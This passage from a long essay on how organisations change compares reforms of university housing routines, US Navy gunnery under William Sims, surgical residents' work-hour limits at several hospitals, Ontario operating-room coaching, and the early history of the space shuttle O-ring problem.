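Inspecting rooms was part of the building directors' job, so one of them could change how it was done and the others could follow. Hiring and moving in involved all the halls, so a central administrator had to change those routines. In each case the people with authority over the routine wanted the change, and Feldman listed their support among the conditions that made it possible. The staff also had a year between rounds, many of them were professionals with some freedom in how they worked, and the department's units were only loosely connected. Crozier's clerical workers had almost none of these advantages. The unit Feldman observed most closely had welcomed her, so it may have been unusually open to looking at its own work. She warned that the potential for change might not be realised elsewhere.

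The reforms threatened nobody's job, as far as Feldman reports, and the new move-in process left everyone she observed better off. The hiring reform did leave the building directors with less control over the make-up of their teams and less information about their own halls. But they had agreed to it before they knew this. If they had foreseen the result, they might have resisted from the start, as the managers of Crozier's Clerical Agency resisted their ministry's plan.

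The hiring reform also resembles one turn of Crozier's vicious circle, since staff complained about a problem and the centre responded by taking over decisions that people closer to the work used to make. In this case, though, the building directors could still choose among the applicants who passed the screening, and could sometimes get round it.

Feldman thought these changes profoundly affected the department's structure. The specialist groups connected student staff with experts outside their halls, and the building directors' job moved closer to what the administrators wanted. But the department kept its hierarchy and its purpose of housing and educating students, so in Greenwood and Hinings's terms the change was convergent. It also fits Griffiths's proposition that insiders mostly clarify existing rules and internal procedures. Four years may be too short to tell whether the specialist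 groups would eventually have replaced the hall as the centre of the staff's working life. In Feldman's account, the building directors found ways around the new hiring rules during those years rather than trying to bring back the old way of hiring.

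## Naval gunnery reform in the United States, 1900 to 1909

Unlike the building directors in Feldman's study, who could change the routines they ran, William Sims, a lieutenant in the United States Navy, wanted to change a routine that other people controlled. In 1900 he learned a way of aiming ships' guns that let gunners hit their targets far more often. He spent two years trying to persuade the Navy's offices in Washington to adopt it. They ignored him and then told him that the method was physically impossible. Late in 1901 he wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, and about a year later he was in charge of target practice for the whole Navy.

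The story is famous because of an essay by the historian Elting Morison (1950), which later appeared as "Gunfire at Sea" in his book *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*. Morison concluded that the Navy could not have reformed itself. He had married one of Sims's daughters, according to the Naval War College Archives' *William S. Sims papers*, and had written Sims's biography, so he was not a detached observer. Later writers have found that Sims had more help inside the Navy than the essay mentions.

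### Hitting a target from a rolling ship

Before 1898, a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired a ship's gun, estimated the distance to the target and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle. He then left the barrel alone, looked along open sights like those on a rifle, and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target, so he could fire only as often as the ship rolled. He also had to decide to fire slightly early, because a moment passed between deciding and pressing the button. This delay differed from man to man, and each pointer learned his own through long practice. Some guns had telescopic sights, but pointers rarely used them when firing because the sights moved with the barrel and the recoil drove them into the pointer's eye.

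In 1898, Percy Scott, a British naval captain, was watching target practice in rough weather on his ship, HMS *Scylla*, when he noticed one pointer shooting better than the rest. The man was turning his wheel back and forth, without realising it, to cancel part of the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears on all the ship's guns so that any pointer could move the barrel quickly enough to keep his sights on the target throughout the roll, a method called continuous-aim firing. He also mounted the telescope on a sleeve that stayed in place as the barrel recoiled through it. For daily practice, he fixed a small target at the mouth of the gun. A crank moved the target up and down while the pointer followed it and shot at it with a small rifle fixed inside the gun.

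American naval gunnery was very poor before the reform. In the war with Spain in 1898, Morison reports, American ships fired 9,500 shots at fairly close range, and 121 of them hit, a little over 1%. In 1899 five ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and together put two shots through its sails. Six years later, one naval gunner hit a target at the same distance fifteen times in a minute, and half of his shots landed in a bull's eye about four feet square.

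Morison estimated that accuracy in the British and American navies had increased by about 3,000% in six years. His examples exaggerate the change, because they compare five whole ships with one excellent gunner. Albert Niblack, an American officer, gave fuller figures in "The Tactics of the Gun" (Marine Review, 1902). He put the American hit rate at the battle of Santiago in 1898 at under 4%. For the British target practice of 1902, the figures in Marine Review cover 82 six-inch guns on seven ships, which fired 867 shots and made 518 hits, or nearly 60%. The British scores come from peacetime contests and include only the ships whose results Niblack had seen by then. But only one of the seven ships was Scott's, so good shooting no longer depended on his being aboard.

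### Silence, then a test on dry land

Sims sailed to the China Station, the navies' posting in East Asian waters, in the new battleship *Kentucky*, and met Scott there. He was already a critic of his own service. Hone (2013), in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, describes his horror at the openings in the *Kentucky*'s gun turrets, which were big enough to let in four twelve-inch shells at once. With Scott's help, Sims altered the gear on his own ship, and within a few months his gun crews were making remarkable scores. As a lieutenant he could change how men aimed on one ship, but to change the rest of the fleet he needed the Bureau of Ordnance, the Washington office responsible for gunnery equipment.

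Sims sent thirteen official reports over two years. They gave the scores of Scott's ships and later of his own, described the gears and the training, and explained why American equipment needed changes. The elevating gear was often too slow to follow a target through a roll, and the cross-wires in the telescopes were so thick that they hid the target.

Sims sent his reports to both the Bureau of Ordnance and the Bureau of Navigation, but at first nobody answered. Staff filed the reports, and cockroaches ate parts of some of them. Sims then made his language shocking so that his papers would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files", and sent copies to other officers in the fleet.

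The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance replied that American equipment was generally as good as British equipment, so the fault had to lie with the gun pointers, whom the ships' own officers trained. He also wrote that continuous-aim firing was impossible. The bureau had tried it with a six-inch gun, and five men working the elevating gear could not produce enough power to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

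The standard equipment of the two navies was similar, but Scott had altered his. The bureau's experiment was also flawed. The bureau ran it on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to swing a heavy barrel up and down by their own effort. At sea, the ship rolls while the barrel's inertia tends to keep it pointing in the same direction, which makes the pointer's work easier. The bureau had therefore tested a harder task than the one Sims described. Pointers on British and American ships were already doing what the bureau's chief had called impossible.

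The office that ran the experiment had also designed the equipment Sims was criticising, and nobody on the China Station could order the office to repeat the test at sea. Morison does not suggest that anyone rigged the experiment. When Sims persisted, officials added remarks to his reports calling him a crack-brained egotist and a falsifier of evidence.

### Why officers defended the old gunnery

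Morison gives some simple reasons for the resistance. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, criticizing devices that his readers had designed. The Navy had also just won a war with the old gunnery, so improvement did not seem urgent.

Morison gave more weight to another reason. He saw the Navy as a society as well as a fighting force, whose members had arranged their ranks, habits and loyalties around its weapons. In the forty years after the Civil War, steam turbines, electric motors, explosive shells and steel armour had each disturbed ship design and tactics, and officers had learned that a new weapon usually changed their relative importance. Continuous-aim firing did this too. Good shooting had been the personal skill of a few pointers, and other officers had not taken the gunnery officer very seriously. Scott's training gave pointers a fairly uniform skill, and after 1903 the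 gunnery officer became one of the most powerful people on a ship, which soon showed in the promotion lists.

The evidence for this second reason is weaker. Bureau officials defended their equipment in writing, but Morison inferred from later events that the opponents feared for the social order. He allowed that they may not have recognised this fear in themselves, which makes his explanation hard to disprove.

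Morison also blamed Sims, who told a friend that he wanted "scalps or nothing". Morison thought this tone made it impossible for self-respecting men to give way without looking weak or wrong. But Sims adopted it only after his earlier reports had gone unanswered. Hone writes that Sims had won over his furious fellow officers on the *Kentucky* by patiently repeating the facts. Those officers served with him every day and could look at the turrets for themselves, whereas the officials in Washington could ignore his letters.

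Morison thought people had identified with too small a part of the Navy's work. Some identified with a device, some with a settled way of life, and Sims with rebellion. He compared them with American steelmakers. Between 1864 and 1871, ten companies began to use the new Bessemer process, and nine of them imported experienced English workmen. The tenth, the Cambria Company, used Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine led at first, but by the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead, because the Englishmen resisted every refinement of the process they knew, while the farm boys just learned it. The farm boys had no authority over anyone, but as newcomers they had the advantage of having no old skill to defend.

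### What the president did

In Morison's essay, Roosevelt ends the deadlock. The essay quotes the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan's rule that no military service should or can reform itself and that it must get help from outside. Like Crozier's reformers from the *Grands Corps*, Roosevelt was an outsider in the sense that matters most here, because nobody in the Navy could promote or dismiss him. But he knew the Navy well. According to Hone, he had been its assistant secretary while Sims was naval attaché in Paris, and had already read and valued Sims's reports when Sims wrote to him.

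Roosevelt became president in September 1901, after William McKinley's assassination, and Sims wrote to him in November. Letters in the Theodore Roosevelt Digital Library show a cautious response. Sims's letter and memorandum went to William Cowles, a naval officer married to Roosevelt's sister. When he returned them on 17 December, Cowles (1901), in *Letter from William S. Cowles to Theodore Roosevelt*, called Sims an alarmist but wanted him encouraged to improve gunnery and target practice. Ten days later Roosevelt (1901), in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Sowden Sims*, thanked Sims for his suggestions and told him that he was too pessimistic about American ships, but that he would rather Sims thought the Navy not good enough than too good. Roosevelt had thus formed his view of a complaint against the Navy with a naval officer's help.

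Sims stayed in Asia for most of another year. The Naval War College Archives connect his recall in 1902 with the Atlantic Fleet's poor shooting. Roosevelt then made him Inspector of Target Practice. Hone adds that Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had made sure in 1901 that Sims's papers reached the Navy Department, and that Admiral Henry Taylor saw to it that Sims got the post. Taylor was chief of the Bureau of Navigation, one of the two bureaus that had left Sims's reports unanswered.

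Niblack had held the post since 1901, and according to Hone, Sims sought it because he knew that Niblack was about to leave. They were friends who had graduated from the Naval Academy in the same year. Morison's essay does not mention Niblack. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, credits him with preparing the way for Sims as the first inspector, and describes him as a driving force behind the Navy's modernisation whom Sims has overshadowed. Niblack's 1902 paper supports this. He told an audience of naval architects and engineers that the guns and methods of 1898 would now invite "disastrous and bitter defeat", and he urged the Navy above all to train its men. He publicly made many of Sims's arguments, using British figures, before Sims had had time to achieve anything as his successor.

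Persuasion among officers mattered too. In the published discussion of Niblack's *The Elements of Fleet Tactics* (1906), Commander Bradley Fiske said that the writings of Sims and Alger had made the Navy aware that its gunnery was backward. Fiske himself had put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892 and sketched the idea of continuous aim, but his commanding officer dismissed the sight as useless and he moved on to other inventions.

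The Navy therefore already had the post, some of the knowledge and several sympathetic senior officers. Roosevelt added an inspector whom the Bureau of Ordnance could no longer ignore. Sims held the job for six and a half years and wrote to the president directly throughout. In another *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Sowden Sims* (1905), the president said he was pleased with the improved marksmanship. Sims reported successful long-range tests in Cape Cod Bay in *Letter from William Sowden Sims to Theodore Roosevelt* (1906). The officers of the battleship *Missouri* had already drawn him as the "Czar" of gunnery on a cartoon invitation to dinner, which survives in the Naval Historical Center's *Lieutenant Commander William S. Sims, USN, Inspector of Target Practice*. Some officers still resisted, and *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing* (1904) answers critics who called the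 new training trick shooting. But continuous aim eventually spread throughout the fleet.

Roosevelt's support probably made the change much faster and more complete. Some reform might have happened without him, but nobody knows what Niblack or a less combative successor could have persuaded the bureau to do. Sims may also have benefited from the bureaucracy he attacked. The Navy still promoted officers by seniority, so the men who called him a liar had little control over his rank, and he became a lieutenant commander in 1902. He later campaigned to replace seniority with selection.

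Roosevelt's help also had limits. By 1908 Sims and his allies wanted a senior admiral in Washington with authority over the bureaus, including the Bureau of Ordnance. Roosevelt called a conference at the Naval War College and got the admirals to agree on how to design future ships, but not on the new post. Many fleet officers wanted control to stay with the fleet's commander, technical specialists defended the bureaus, and civilians feared for the powers of the Secretary of the Navy. The question was still unsettled when Roosevelt left office in March 1909. Congress created the post of Chief of Naval Operations in 1915, and Hone traces the legislation to Fiske's ideas. The gunnery reform was convergent in Greenwood and Hinings's terms, because it changed how crews aimed but left the offices that had obstructed the new method with their powers.

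### Civilians or senior officers

Scholars of military innovation later disagreed about whether cases like this are typical. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, Barry Posen argued that armed services seldom make major changes on their own and that civilian leaders have to intervene, usually because they fear defeat. Since civilians lack military expertise, they often rely on a maverick officer who has it. Sims and Roosevelt fit this description closely, except that Sims sought out Roosevelt.

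Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) summarizes his argument, innovation comes slowly from within a service as its groups compete for prominence. His examples include aircraft carriers in the US Navy and amphibious landings in the Marine Corps. On his account, respected senior officers work out a new idea of how to win the next war, then open a path of promotion for younger officers who practise it, so that these officers eventually run the service. He held that a maverick cannot do this because his colleagues do not trust him. The gunnery case also offers some support for Rosen. Gunnery officers rose in the promotion lists, and Hone notes that younger men whom Sims had mentored helped lead the Navy between the wars. But these careers followed Roosevelt's intervention, so they do much more to explain why the reform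 lasted than how it started.

Posen's best-known example is British air defence. In the 1930s many people believed that bombers would always get through, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) had built its doctrine around bombing the enemy in return. Yet by 1940 Britain had linked radar stations, ground observers and control rooms to fighter squadrons in a system that defeated the German daylight raids. Civilians clearly influenced this. In late 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, pressed a reluctant Air Staff to put fighters ahead of bombers. But the RAF had set up Fighter Command the year before, and its first commander, Hugh Dowding, had been in charge of the service's research when work on radar began. In the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought*, Derek Wood attributes the decision to build the defences to the RAF and the government together.

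Dowding is an awkward case for both theories. Braun, in *The Command and Leadership Competence of Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding*, quotes a contemporary who called him difficult and self-opinionated, which sounds like Posen's maverick. But Dowding had expected to become Chief of the Air Staff, the head of the service, which an officer on its margins would hardly expect. He was the kind of senior insider Rosen had in mind. Yet his work on air defence did not take him to the top post, and the RAF removed him from Fighter Command immediately after the Battle of Britain. Rosen's claim is mainly about younger officers, however, and testing it would require evidence from the careers of the men who served under Dowding.

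Adam Grissom's 2006 review, *The Future of Military Innovation Studies*, sorted the research into four schools, which stressed civilian control, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and military culture. Grissom found that all four explained innovation as something leaders impose from above, and he urged scholars to study changes that begin lower down. Others classify the theories differently, and Small Wars Journal calls Rosen's a bottom-up account. But Grissom's criticism applies well to gunnery, because the method came from an unnamed sailor on the *Scylla* who was turning his wheel without thinking about it, and neither ministers nor admirals had asked for it.

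*The Micropolitics of "the Army You Have"* (Joyce, 2012) gives middle-ranking officers the central role in replacing the US Army's fighting doctrine after the Vietnam War. These officers first began to describe the army's task differently among themselves, partly in its own journals, where civilian critics also wrote. Reformers then formed alliances with influential people inside and outside the government and pressed the army's leaders to change. Sims had similarly sent copies of his reports round the fleet before he wrote to the president.

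## Shorter hours for surgical residents

Sims had to go outside the Navy because the offices above him opposed his reform. In American teaching hospitals, an outside body ordered shorter hours for residents, who are doctors learning a specialty after medical school, and the heads of surgery supported the change. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which approves residency programmes, limited residents' working week to 80 hours from July 2003. Surgical residents had been working 100 to 120 hours a week.

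Katherine Kellogg, who studies management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed two hospitals through this reform from April 2002 to June 2003 for *Operating Room* (2009). The hospitals, which Kellogg gave the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore, were in the same region and each trained about 40 surgical residents. Both introduced new schedules in July 2002 to prepare for the limit. By the end of the study, residents had changed how they worked at Advent but not at Bayshore.

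### Asking a senior to do an intern's work

Surgical residents worked in teams under staff surgeons, who had completed their training. A fifth-year resident, the chief, planned the patients' care. Seniors, in their second to fourth years, dealt with complicated cases, and interns, in their first year, did the routine work. Interns worked from four in the morning until nine at night, six days a week, and also stayed overnight twice a week.

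The directors of surgery at both hospitals created a night team of three residents released from other training placements. Residents now spent about one night a month on call. Chiefs and seniors dropped to 80 hours a week with no loss of pay, but interns dropped only to about 100. To reach 80, interns had to arrive at six and leave at seven, which meant handing unfinished paperwork and routine patient checks to the night team.

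Seniors filled the night posts, so an intern had to ask someone above her to do work that seniors no longer did. Surgeons' customs forbade this. Many surgeons also believed that one resident should care for a patient from start to finish, and that residents learned by being there. They admired the "iron man" who could bear any hours. As a result, many chiefs and seniors opposed handing over routine work, although the new schedule had shortened their own week by 20 hours. In MIT News' *A different operating procedure*, Kellogg says she was surprised that many trainees did not want shorter hours, even though they often fell asleep while she was observing them.

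Interns at both hospitals tried to hand work over when the schedules began, but soon gave up. Night seniors rolled their eyes and gossiped about them to the staff surgeons. Several staff surgeons told Kellogg that they spent less time teaching interns who they heard were handing work over. Interns needed these surgeons' good opinion to get further training and jobs.

The directors had little authority over the daily work of the staff surgeons. They made the chiefs responsible for the new schedule. They did not ask residents to record their hours, because the council could have demanded the records during an inspection and the directors wanted to get the system working first. The council's power to inspect therefore gave even supportive managers a reason not to measure compliance.

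### The meetings at Advent

Each hospital had residents who wanted the change. Some were women who wanted more time outside work, and some were men who shared the work at home or cared less about the iron-man image. Others enjoyed looking after patients on the wards or were going into other specialties. Of the chief and senior residents Kellogg interviewed beforehand, 12 of 28 at Advent and 11 of 17 at Bayshore supported the reform, so Bayshore did not lack reformers.

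At both hospitals, supporters of the reform told each other at lunch and in the on-call rooms how they had defied the old guard. After about five months, they persuaded the directors to insist on the new rule again. Interns resumed handing over work, but hostile senior residents on the night shift left it undone and claimed to have forgotten. Some patients were not ready for their operations the next morning, and chiefs who opposed the reform blamed the interns.

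From this point the hospitals diverged. Kellogg attributed the difference to what she called relational spaces, where reformers from every position that has to change (inclusion) can meet away from defenders of the old practice (isolation) and talk about more than the task at hand (interaction). Lunch tables gave reformers isolation and interaction but not inclusion, because someone was always operating and the whole team never ate together.

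At Advent, the daily meeting called afternoon rounds satisfied all three conditions in some months. Each team reviewed its patients in a conference room or a quiet part of a ward, and the residents had time to chat. The chief, the senior and the intern attended, and the night resident usually joined for part of it. The hospital assigned residents to teams at random and changed the teams roughly every month, so sometimes everyone in the room supported the reform.

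At Bayshore, even a team made up entirely of reformers had no such meeting. Its residents held rounds in their lounge, where people from other teams were working at computers. The residents discussed only the patients, and usually either the chief or the senior resident joined the intern while the other telephoned later. Advent's lounge had a television but no computers, and residents there saw it as a place to relax, not to hold rounds.

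At both hospitals, interns who arrived at six no longer had time to write patient notes before operations began at seven. At Advent, the night resident offered during rounds to write them, and the chief agreed that the intern could do them later in the day if the night had been busy. A night resident at Bayshore made the same offer to her intern, but one night she could not write them. The intern had to write them during a conference and thought he had failed at his own job. The chief, who had taken no part in the arrangement, also blamed him.

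Kellogg took detailed notes on 31 rounds by teams of reformers at Advent. The residents identified problems with the new way of working together in 61% of these rounds and negotiated solutions in 55%. She saw neither in 22 rounds at Bayshore, nor at the lunch tables of either hospital.

Because Advent's interns knew that some chiefs and night residents would back them, they kept handing over work even when others punished them for it. Tasks were left undone, and the staff surgeons complained to the directors. Reformers replied that handovers went smoothly on teams where everyone cooperated. They proposed replacing the seniors who covered occasional nights with one intern, who would work nights for a whole placement. The staff surgeons refused at first, because they would lose that intern's help during the day, but they gave way ten and a half months after the new schedule began. Bayshore's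 surgeons also refused this proposal, but reformers there had stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons had no growing problem that agreeing would solve.

Before the new schedules, interns at both hospitals handed over routine work in none of the exchanges Kellogg tracked. Afterwards, they did so in 91% of 35 exchanges at Advent and none of 30 at Bayshore. In Crozier's offices, change came only after a crisis that started elsewhere. Advent's reformers helped cause their own crisis by continuing to follow a rule that their opponents were ignoring. They also won partly by working around the hierarchy, since an intern now did some of the night work that seniors had refused to do.

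### How a coalition broke up at Calhoun

*Making the Cut* (Kellogg, 2012) compares Advent with a third hospital, which Kellogg called Calhoun, where relational spaces were not enough. Calhoun started its new schedule in July 2003, when the limit came into force. Its reformers, like Advent's, had rounds where they could meet without their opponents. At the start of the year, 13 of the 16 chiefs and interns Kellogg interviewed at Calhoun consistently followed the new practices. By the end, only three did, all of them female chiefs. At Advent, the number rose from 10 of 14 to all 14.

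Defenders at both hospitals tried to split the reformers by attacking the men among them. They called handing over work soft and feminine, and they mocked the men who did it, including an intern at Calhoun who left at the end of his shift to go to a picnic. Men who gave up the new practices could be included in the jokes and outings again, and sometimes got to perform an operation above their level. Kellogg called these status-based countertactics, because they threatened the men with the lower standing that women had in surgery.

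Men at Advent mostly shrugged off the insults, but at Calhoun all seven male reformers abandoned the new practices. Kellogg attributed the difference to how secure the men had felt beforehand. By chance, three of Calhoun's eight chiefs were women that year, compared with one of Advent's seven. Calhoun's women also dressed and behaved more like the high-status men, which blurred the distinction that the men's privileges depended on. One male chief who had supported the reform changed his vote for a teaching award so that "the women wouldn't win".

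The interns' behaviour supports her explanation. Once the male chiefs had abandoned the reform, male interns came in on Saturdays even when female chiefs told them not to. Female interns used the new practices with female chiefs and dropped them with male ones. If all the interns had been obeying their chiefs, the men should also have left on time when a woman was in charge.

But the evidence from Calhoun is weaker than the evidence from Bayshore because it comes mainly from interviews at the start and end of the year, not from daily observation. Kellogg acknowledged that Calhoun's defenders may have used these tactics more aggressively, which is hard to measure through interviews. She also suggested that women might have kept the men's support by appearing less threatening, but this would have meant respecting the hierarchy that many of them wanted to change.

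### What a comparison of so few hospitals can prove

In *Challenging Operations*, her book on all three hospitals, Kellogg (2011) counts two as failures. Three cases are too few to establish how often relational spaces are needed, but she designed the comparison to exclude some rival explanations. Bayshore had proportionally more reformers than Advent and a higher share of women, who generally favoured the change. Advent's training programme had higher status, but Kellogg argued that if status or culture had caused the change, residents would also have tried the new practices in rounds that included defenders, and she never saw them do so. Reformers could not have arranged to be together, because the hospital had assigned the teams before the year began.

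But in rounds without defenders, there was also nobody to object to the reform. The teams of reformers at Bayshore show that the absence of objectors was not enough, but the argument then depends on comparing rounds at two different hospitals. Kellogg acknowledged that the reformers at Advent might have had more skill or better connections. Both hospitals had supportive directors, committed reformers and places to meet at lunch, so her comparison cannot show whether the change would have happened without them.

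Kellogg stopped observing Bayshore in June 2003, the month before the limit took effect, so her measurements there show that it failed to prepare, not how it behaved under the rule. *Making the Cut* also mentions that the council was due to inspect Advent during the year of the change, whereas Calhoun's next inspection was several years away. Kellogg thought that Calhoun was under more pressure because the limit was already in force there. But surgeons may worry more about an inspector who is coming this year than about a rule that nobody will check for several years. Her list of the features that Advent and Bayshore shared does not include the date of their next inspection. If only Advent expected an inspection soon, the council may deserve more credit for the change than she gave it.

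### Compliance across the country

*Interns’ Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits* (Landrigan, Barger and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger survey of how far hospitals obeyed the new limits. Interns in all specialties reported their hours every month, without being told that the study was about compliance. In 2003–4, the first year of the rule, interns in 43 of 64 general surgery programmes reported at least one month in which they averaged more than 80 hours a week. Kellogg's figure that only 33% of these programmes complied comes from the other 21.

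She described the remaining 67% as complying only ceremonially, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, but the survey does not support so strong a claim. A programme fell into that group if a single intern reported a violation in a single month. The 1,278 interns who took part that year were volunteers, about 7% of those the researchers had tried to reach. The survey could also have missed violations at hospitals that sent in few reports. Hospitals with no reported violations had sent in 6 monthly reports on average, compared with 25 from the others.

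The accreditation council's own figures were far lower. It found that 5% of programmes broke the rules and that 3.3% of residents reported exceeding 80 hours. The council said in its defence, Inside Higher Ed reported, that it had surveyed more than 100,000 residents and did not condemn a hospital just because one of them had worked too long. Landrigan answered that residents had a reason to lie to the council because it both collected the figures and punished the hospitals. Its strongest penalty was to withdraw a programme's accreditation, which would also harm the careers of the residents who had reported the problem. He wanted one body to collect the data and another to enforce the rules.

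What happened at Calhoun supports his claim. According to *Making the Cut*, residents there falsified the time sheets they sent to the council. One intern told Kellogg, "I would be a fool to report Calhoun and ruin my own training."

Even so, the rule shortened interns' hours somewhat. Across all specialties, Landrigan and colleagues found that interns' average week fell from 70.7 hours to 66.6, and the share of weeks longer than 80 hours fell from 40% to 29%. Penalties may have made a difference too. New York and Puerto Rico were the only places with laws enforcing limits on residents' hours. Interns reported shifts of more than 30 hours at 37.5% of the hospitals there, compared with 84% elsewhere. The difference was much smaller for the 80-hour limit, at 72% compared with 83%. These laws also set a stricter limit on a single shift, 24 hours instead of 30, and the comparison includes only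 32 hospitals from the two places. Still, it suggests that an outsider's power to punish violations matters as well as what the rule requires.

### Coaches from other hospitals

The council's inspectors were outsiders with the power to punish. A programme in the Canadian province of Ontario used outsiders who could neither punish nor reward. The provincial health ministry sent teams of coaches to hospitals that asked for help running their operating rooms more efficiently. Each team had a doctor and three managers, all of whom did similar jobs at other hospitals. They stayed for three days and had no authority to give orders.

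Nigam, Sackett and Golden (2022), in *Duality and Social Position*, report on seven of these visits, which Nigam observed. At a hospital they call Eagle, the operating room manager knew that provincial standards required a thorough cleaning at the end of every day, but Eagle did one about once a month. She had shown the standards to the cleaning manager, who replied that she did not have the staff. When a coach mentioned the daily standard, a housekeeper asked whether anyone actually met it, and the coach described how her own hospital did. The coaches then took the matter to the chief executive, who was surprised and began to treat it as a priority.

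Eagle's manager was also a coach in the programme. When she coached at another hospital, staff treated her as an expert and discussed with her how they chose new equipment. At Eagle, doctors who disliked her decisions went to her superiors. She had the same knowledge in both places, so Nigam and colleagues concluded that people treated her differently because they expected different things of her. Staff expected a coach to collect everyone's views, ask awkward questions and speak frankly to senior management.

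The coaches were outsiders with an insider's professional standing. They could tell staff that they faced the same problems in their own jobs. The aloof ministry official who tried to reform Crozier's Clerical Agency could not. At a hospital called Brew, surgeons wanted a large new operating suite and administrators wanted modest alterations, and their dispute had blocked any improvement. The coaches pressed the chief of surgery to say what he would accept with the money available. He agreed to the alterations, provided that the administration and the ministry understood that the hospital really needed a new suite.

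Nigam and colleagues measured what people promised by the end of the visit, not what they did afterwards. The hospitals had asked for help, and the study had no comparison group without coaches. Within these limits, the coaches made progress on problems that had long been stuck, but they generally could not win support for changes to clinical practice or to matters under doctors' control. Surgeons regarded patient handovers as under their control, so similar coaches might well have failed at Bayshore.

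### Later rules and the effect on patients

In 2007 Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to examine residents' hours. *Making the Cut* recounts that the institute's 2008 report found enough inaccurate reporting of hours to suggest that many hospitals were breaking limits they were thought to obey. The report also presented detailed evidence that tired people make more mistakes. In 2011 the council tightened its rules, keeping the 80-hour week but limiting first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch. Other residents could work 24 hours and spend up to four more handing over their patients.

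Compliance may have improved by then. In *Perceptions of the 2011 ACGME duty hour requirements among residents*, a survey of 390 residents at one large medical centre, 93% agreed their institution respected the rules, and only 11% said they had exceeded 80 hours a week more than rarely in the past year. But 80% thought breaking the rules was sometimes justified, and the survey relied on self-reports.

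Surgeons continued to argue that shorter shifts harmed patients by increasing the number of handovers. Landrigan and colleagues cite a trial in which interns made serious errors significantly more often on shifts of 24 to 30 hours than on shifts of 16 hours or less. But Northwestern University (2016) pointed to two later reviews, which suggested that the limits had led to more deaths and serious complications among surgical patients.

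According to MDedge, the FIRST trial, run in 2014–15, randomly assigned 59 surgical training programmes to the existing rules on hours and 58 to flexible rules that allowed longer shifts and shorter breaks. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication within 30 days under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the existing ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FIRST Trial's *Study Details* also show no significant difference in residents' overall satisfaction with their education.

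Both sides used the trial to support their position. Its leader, Bilimoria, hoped that the council would use the result to revise the rules, since longer shifts had done no measurable harm. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, an accompanying editorial argued that if the stricter rules did not endanger patients, there was no strong reason to abandon them. Relias Media reported that Public Citizen, a campaigning group that had long called for shorter hours, dismissed the researchers' conclusions as "self-serving". Professional bodies of surgeons had funded the trial.

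The trial cannot show whether the 2003 reform was good for patients, because both groups kept the 80-hour week. It also compared programmes by the rules they had to follow, so any effect of long shifts would be hard to detect if residents in the two groups worked similar hours. At Advent, where hours did fall, chiefs who had opposed the reform told Kellogg they had seen no harm to patients beyond minor delays, but she could not measure errors.

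In 2017 the council dropped the 16-hour limit and let first-year residents work the same shifts as their seniors, while keeping the 80-hour week. It had already suspended some of its rules for the FIRST trial. Surgeons who wanted longer shifts now got them without having to break the rules, as defenders of long hours at Calhoun had done. They succeeded partly because the council belonged to the medical profession. The federal government had considered regulating residents' hours itself but left the task to the council.

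## NASA's safety organisation before and after two shuttle losses

NASA, the American space agency, relied mainly on safety staff who worked for the people they were supposed to check, whereas the council that limited residents' hours did not belong to any of the hospitals it inspected. NASA lost two space shuttles with their crews, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. In both cases engineers had known of the fault from earlier flights, and some raised it with managers while there was still time to keep the crew out of danger or perhaps rescue them. After each loss, an outside inquiry demanded a stronger and more independent safety organisation.

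### The O-rings, flight by flight

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in steel segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. A similar joint attached the nozzle. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters.

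After the Challenger accident, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem to a 1977 test in which a booster joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, both signed by his branch chief, and the commission found no reply to either.

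In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the pressure rose. It moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so a headquarters official waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to treat the second ring as a backup in most circumstances.

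| Launch | Joint temperature | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted the possibility of some erosion on the next flight |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Accepted the risk, which Thiokol called undesirable |
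| April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, and its backup had lost 0.032 inch | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Soot behind the primary rings of two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |

According to the commission's flight table, one of the first nine flights had a damaged field joint, as did six of the next fifteen.

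NASA's leak test probably made the joint problems worse. Technicians checked each joint by forcing air between the two rings. NASA had raised the pressure because the putty could hide a leak, but the stronger blast made holes in the putty, and hot gas shot through them onto the rings. Nozzle joints had problems on 12% of flights at the original pressure, on 56% when NASA doubled it and on 88% when NASA doubled it again. NASA and Thiokol knew of this effect but kept the higher pressure because it made the test reliable.

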